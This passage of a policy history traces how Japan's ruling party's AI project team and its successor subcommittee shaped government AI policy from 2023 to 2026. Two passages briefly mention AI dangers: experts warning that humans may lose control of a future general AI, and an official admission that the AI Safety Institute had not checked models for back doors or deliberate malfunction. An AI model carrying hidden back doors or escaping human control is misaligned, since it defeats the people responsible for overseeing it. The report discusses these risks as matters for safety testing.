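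The Policy Research Council then approved the text as party policy, probably between 13 April and 9 May, when the AI and web3 teams submitted their white papers to Kishida at his official residence. Taira announced the approval of both papers in a post that nishio reproduced without a date, so the exact day is uncertain. On 16 May the digital headquarters included the AI team's proposals in *Digital Nippon 2023*.

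### What the white paper asked for

The LDP's English summary, *The AI White Paper* (2023), lists the white paper's five chapters as a new national strategy, Japan's capacity to develop AI, AI use in government, AI use in the private sector, and regulation.

In the first chapter, the team asked for a "command post", a single body to direct AI policy across the ministries. The second chapter covered models, computing power and data. The team complained that Japan had excellent medical records but stored them in incompatible formats. It noted that foreign image generators depicted Japanese subjects poorly because they had been trained on too little Japanese material. It wanted the state to build collections of Japanese text and supply suitable data to model developers at home and abroad.

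The chapter on government was the most practical. The team wanted ministries to start several small trials at once, such as using AI to draft ministers' answers in the Diet, take minutes and check application forms for mistakes. For companies, the team recommended quickly studying how foundation models would affect each industry and appointing a chief digital officer in every large firm.

The team asked the government to study measures, including legal ones, against its three classes of serious risk (to human rights and safety, national security and democracy), but did not propose a specific law. It also warned in the draft that if Japan chose rules wholly unlike those of Europe and the United States, the risks would eventually outweigh the benefits, because AI products increasingly crossed borders and the leading foundation models came mainly from American and European platforms. This position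 departed from the government's preference for guidelines.

### Altman's visit and the government's first steps

OpenAI's Sam Altman met both Kishida and the AI project team on 10 April, between the draft and the final version. An annex to the team's 2024 white paper lists him as its speaker that day, on the use of ChatGPT and other AI. A Reuters report carried by Arab News Japan, *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023), mentions a separate meeting at the party's headquarters, where Altman said he hoped Japan would play a part in adopting AI and writing the rules for it. He came too late to influence the draft, and there is no evidence that he changed the final version.

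The same report shows that the government was more cautious about using ChatGPT in its own offices than the party, whose team had already asked for immediate trials. The chief cabinet secretary said ministries would consider it if concerns about privacy and cybersecurity could be resolved. Three days earlier, Taro Kono, then the digital minister, had said ChatGPT would be hard to introduce soon because it produced falsehoods.

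The government was setting up its own AI bodies. It planned an AI Strategy Team of officials from several ministries, with a first meeting on 24 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, which cited the Yomiuri Shimbun. The AI Strategy Council began work on 11 May, two days after Kishida received the white paper, and the Cabinet Office briefed the party's AI team on the council that day.

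The delivery of the white paper cannot have led to the council's creation, because two days is too short a time to recruit a council. The draft may still have helped, since it had been available since March and the Cabinet Office had taken part in the first hearing. But Altman's visit and the spread of ChatGPT gave Kishida his own reasons to act.

### How much of the "Big Bang" was the party's work

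The team supported its "Big Bang" claim by pointing to the results after one year. It wrote in the main text of the 2024 white paper that most of the 2023 proposals had been realised, but in the outline diagram it wrote, more cautiously, that most were "realised or under way". The table compares the main requests with what the government did, including after 2024.

| Request in 2023 | What followed |
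|---|---|
| A new national AI strategy | The first AI Basic Plan, in December 2025 |
| A command post for AI policy | The AI Strategy Team and AI Strategy Council in spring 2023, then a headquarters under the prime minister, created by a 2025 law |
| Shared computing power | More than 40 billion yen for computing resources in fiscal 2023 |
| A part in writing international rules, including at the G7 | The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 agreement on principles for advanced AI, which Japan proposed in May 2023 |
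| Trials of AI in ministries | An AI system for all Digital Agency staff in May 2025, with a plan to extend it to over 100,000 officials from May 2026 |
| A study of legal measures against serious risks | An AI law without penalties, in May 2025 |

The government eventually acted on all of these requests, but the most important one took more than two and a half years. In 2023 the government included AI in a wider innovation strategy, despite the team's objection. Digital Watch's *Japan's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* describes how the draft supported domestic development of generative AI and addressed copyright and leaks of confidential information. In June 2025, AI was still only one part of the innovation strategy.

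The "Big Bang" also leaves out much earlier work. Japan's ministry of education and science (MEXT, 2024) traces the state's efforts back to the Fifth Generation Computer project of 1982. It lists an AI technology strategy from March 2017, two years before the better-known AI Strategy 2019, and describes the ministries' later work as based on these strategies. The party was therefore asking for more money and faster progress in several fields where the state was already active.

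Matsuo instead credited the AI Strategy Council, which his 2024 slides described as having been at the centre of policy over the past year. He chaired that council, so his account is no more neutral than the team's. The DIGITIMES report of a shift from ministries to politicians dates from April 2023, before most of the events that such a shift would have to explain.

It is hard to tell how much credit the team deserves for the AI Safety Institute, which studies how to test AI systems for dangers. The team issued an urgent proposal in December 2023 and later wrote that the government had set up the institute in line with it. The government announced the institute on 21 December and opened it in February 2024. But Britain and the United States had announced similar institutes in November, and the Cabinet Office later traced Japan's to the British summit of that month and an instruction from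 Kishida. The proposal may have mattered, but foreign governments had already given Japan the idea and a reason to act quickly.

The case for the team's influence is strongest on the use of AI inside government, because Taira could carry out his own proposals as digital minister from October 2024 to October 2025. In April 2024 his team had asked for new guidelines on how ministries should use AI, taking account of confidential information. The Digital Agency issued guidelines on buying and using generative AI on 27 May 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the AI Strategy Council's fourteenth meeting. The agency had given all its staff access to an AI system on 7 May. By November 2025, just after Taira left, it was planning a tool to draft answers for the Diet, one of the trials his team had suggested in 2023. Another minister might well have done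 much the same by then, since governments elsewhere were adopting AI too.

### The law the team wanted and the law Japan passed

The team kept working after the first white paper. It held 33 sessions between April 2023 and March 2024, starting with Altman's, and spoke with more than 80 experts. It filled some of the gaps in its early hearings by inviting the privacy regulator and local governments, including Yokosuka and Osaka. The list of speakers still has no trade union, artists' organisation or human rights group.

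On 7 March 2024 the team heard from Yoshua Bengio, whom DIGITIMES had wrongly named as a member a year before. He spoke with Matsuo on government policy for advanced AI systems. In its next white paper, dated 11 April, the team noted that experts around the world were warning that humans might lose control of a future general AI, with catastrophic results. The 2023 list of dangers had not included this. Bengio is one of the best-known experts to give this warning, so his visit may have contributed to its inclusion, although the team did not name him in that passage.

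By then the team also wanted some binding rules. In February 2024 volunteers from its working group presented an outline for a "Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI". The group consisted of Okada, Tonomura, Koyano, another lawyer, Hayato Maruta, and Naoto Ikugai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. The team endorsed the general approach in its 2024 white paper. Most companies would follow guidelines voluntarily, while the law would set the minimum necessary safety and transparency duties for models that pose extremely large risks.

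Some observers expected Japan to go that way. An analysis in The Republic of Agora (2025) cites an LDP concept paper from February 2024, almost certainly this outline, and a Cabinet Office paper from that May. Both recommended new rules for large foundation models.

The law that the Diet passed on 28 May 2025 is milder. According to the government's outline of the bill, the law creates a headquarters of all the ministers under the prime minister and requires a basic plan for AI. The government must also issue guidelines, and it can investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and advise the companies involved. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but there are no penalties, and the outline lists no special duties for the makers of the most powerful models. In the outline, the government also cited a survey in which 77 per cent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation.

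At the June meeting of the AI Strategy Council, one member accepted that enforcement was weak but suggested that, without the threat of punishment, officials and companies might raise problems earlier and more openly. This is plausible for companies that want to cooperate, but less so for a developer that finds safety testing expensive and does not want to discuss the results.

The LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) says the comprehensive legal framework the party had proposed "took shape" as the AI law. That is true of the new headquarters and, more loosely, of the decision to legislate. It is misleading about the binding duties for high-risk models, which were the strictest part of the 2024 proposal. The party may have changed its mind in between, since it was in government when the bill passed.

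### People who worked with both the party and the government

Several of the team's advisers later advised the government. Matsuo, Okada and Kitano sat on the AI Strategy Council and then on the expert panel that succeeded it. Sixteen members attended the panel's second meeting, on 4 November 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. At least six of them had spoken to the party's team or helped write its texts: Matsuo, Okada, Kitano, Ikugai, Ren Ito and Shinichi Yamaguchi, a specialist in disinformation. By then Ito had left Stability AI and was chief operating officer of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company he co-founded.

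These appointments made it easy for ideas from the party's meetings to reach the government, but they do not prove that the party chose the advisers. Matsuo had been advising the government on language models since 2022, before the team existed. Japan also has fairly few prominent AI experts, so the party and the government would naturally consult the same ones.

Some of the politicians also moved into government posts. Hideto Kawasaki, a deputy director of the AI team in 2023, was a parliamentary secretary at the communications ministry by June 2025. Ryosei Akazawa, who had chaired the headquarters' disaster team, was economy minister by December 2025. His ministry oversees the AI Safety Institute, so he was partly responsible for carrying out his former colleagues' next request.

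### The subcommittee that replaced the team

The project team no longer exists under its old name. Its work passed to a subcommittee of the same digital headquarters that covers both AI and web3, the subjects of Taira's two former teams. The change happened between April 2024, when the project team issued its second white paper, and December 2025. Taira became the subcommittee's chair under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, according to bitbank's report *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*. It is unclear who led the party's AI work while he was a minister.

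On 19 December 2025 the subcommittee issued an urgent proposal to strengthen the AI Safety Institute. It wanted the institute to test the most advanced models before their developers released them, and to assess the use of AI in cyberattacks. It also wanted to double the institute's staff quickly, from about 30 to 60. It asked every ministry to send people and wanted the institute to pay experts more than ordinary civil servants. It also suggested that Japan host an international AI summit soon.

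Takaichi went further the same day, telling ministers to aim for 200 staff, as in Britain, and to hold the summit as early as possible. The government answered the party's requests in an early 2026 Cabinet Office paper, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* ("Response to the proposals of the LDP's AI and web3 subcommittee"). Officials admitted that the institute had mostly produced guides for companies and lacked the resources to evaluate models itself. It had not examined whether AI systems contained back doors or might malfunction on purpose. The government had set aside 8.8 billion yen to address these shortcomings and was working on higher pay, staff from other ministries and a formal role for the Cabinet Office. The summit could not take place before 2028, because Switzerland had already announced one for 2027.

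This is the clearest written evidence that the government took up a proposal from the team or its successor, but the party did not start the effort. Ministries had discussed the institute informally between May and July 2025, and in November the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, told the expert panel that she wanted to speed up plans to strengthen it. At that meeting, Ikugai suggested using foreign institutes' budgets and staffing as a benchmark, six weeks before the subcommittee chose the British institute as its benchmark. The party probably contributed a list of practical demands when the government was ready to act.

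### *AI White Paper 2.0*

The subcommittee's next major paper, *AI White Paper 2.0*, appeared on 19 May 2026 as part of *Digital Nippon 2026*. The digital headquarters presented the package to the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, two days later. The subcommittee based its argument on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and proposed three changes in how Japan thinks about AI.

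The subcommittee wanted Japan to keep control where dependence would be dangerous, as in defence and public administration, use the best foreign technology elsewhere, and stop treating a home-grown general model as the goal. It called this "AI sovereignty". This fitted the 2023 advice to build on foreign models, but the party now worried much more about who controlled the chips, electricity and data.

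The second change concerned work. In 2023 the team had mainly recommended retraining. Its successor expected unemployment, unstable wages and wider gaps between regions, and also asked for stronger safety nets.

The subcommittee wanted to move the debate on regulation beyond whether to have more or fewer rules. It proposed combining law with technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and with better public understanding of AI. It also wanted stronger action against violations of creators' rights, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026).

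The white paper and the government's mid-2026 draft of a second AI Basic Plan both use the terms "AI sovereignty", "responsible agile governance" and "AX" (AI transformation, the redesign of work around AI). The government may have taken these terms from the party, but the party could also have taken them from the government, whose working groups had been revising the plan since February, three months before the white paper came out.

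In April 2026 the party prepared a proposal to invest one trillion yen over five years in AI for science and to train more than 3,000 experts. It wanted both measures included in the plan's summer revision, according to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, which cited Kyodo News. Unlike in 2023, the party knew when the next government strategy was due and could prepare its requests in time.

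### Taira and Hirai since 2023

On 20 May 2025, Taira, then digital minister, received *Digital Nippon 2025* from his own party's headquarters, according to the Digital Agency, just as Hirai had once received its proposals. Minoru Kiuchi, the science and technology minister, was the minister in charge of the AI law.

After leaving the cabinet, Taira also became head of the party's cybersecurity headquarters. T4I's *Masaaki Taira*, a speaker profile for a 2026 summit on finance and technology, lists this post along with his chairmanship of the AI and web3 subcommittee. At the summit he said that when he creates a project team, "it almost becomes national policy", according to PR Times (2026). His claim describes the use of AI in government better than it describes the AI law.

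Hirai's later role is much less clear. Since late 2025, Taira has been *honbuchō daikō* at the digital headquarters, a deputy who can act for the head, so someone else probably holds the top post. It is uncertain whether that is still Hirai, and no recent statement by him on AI has been found.
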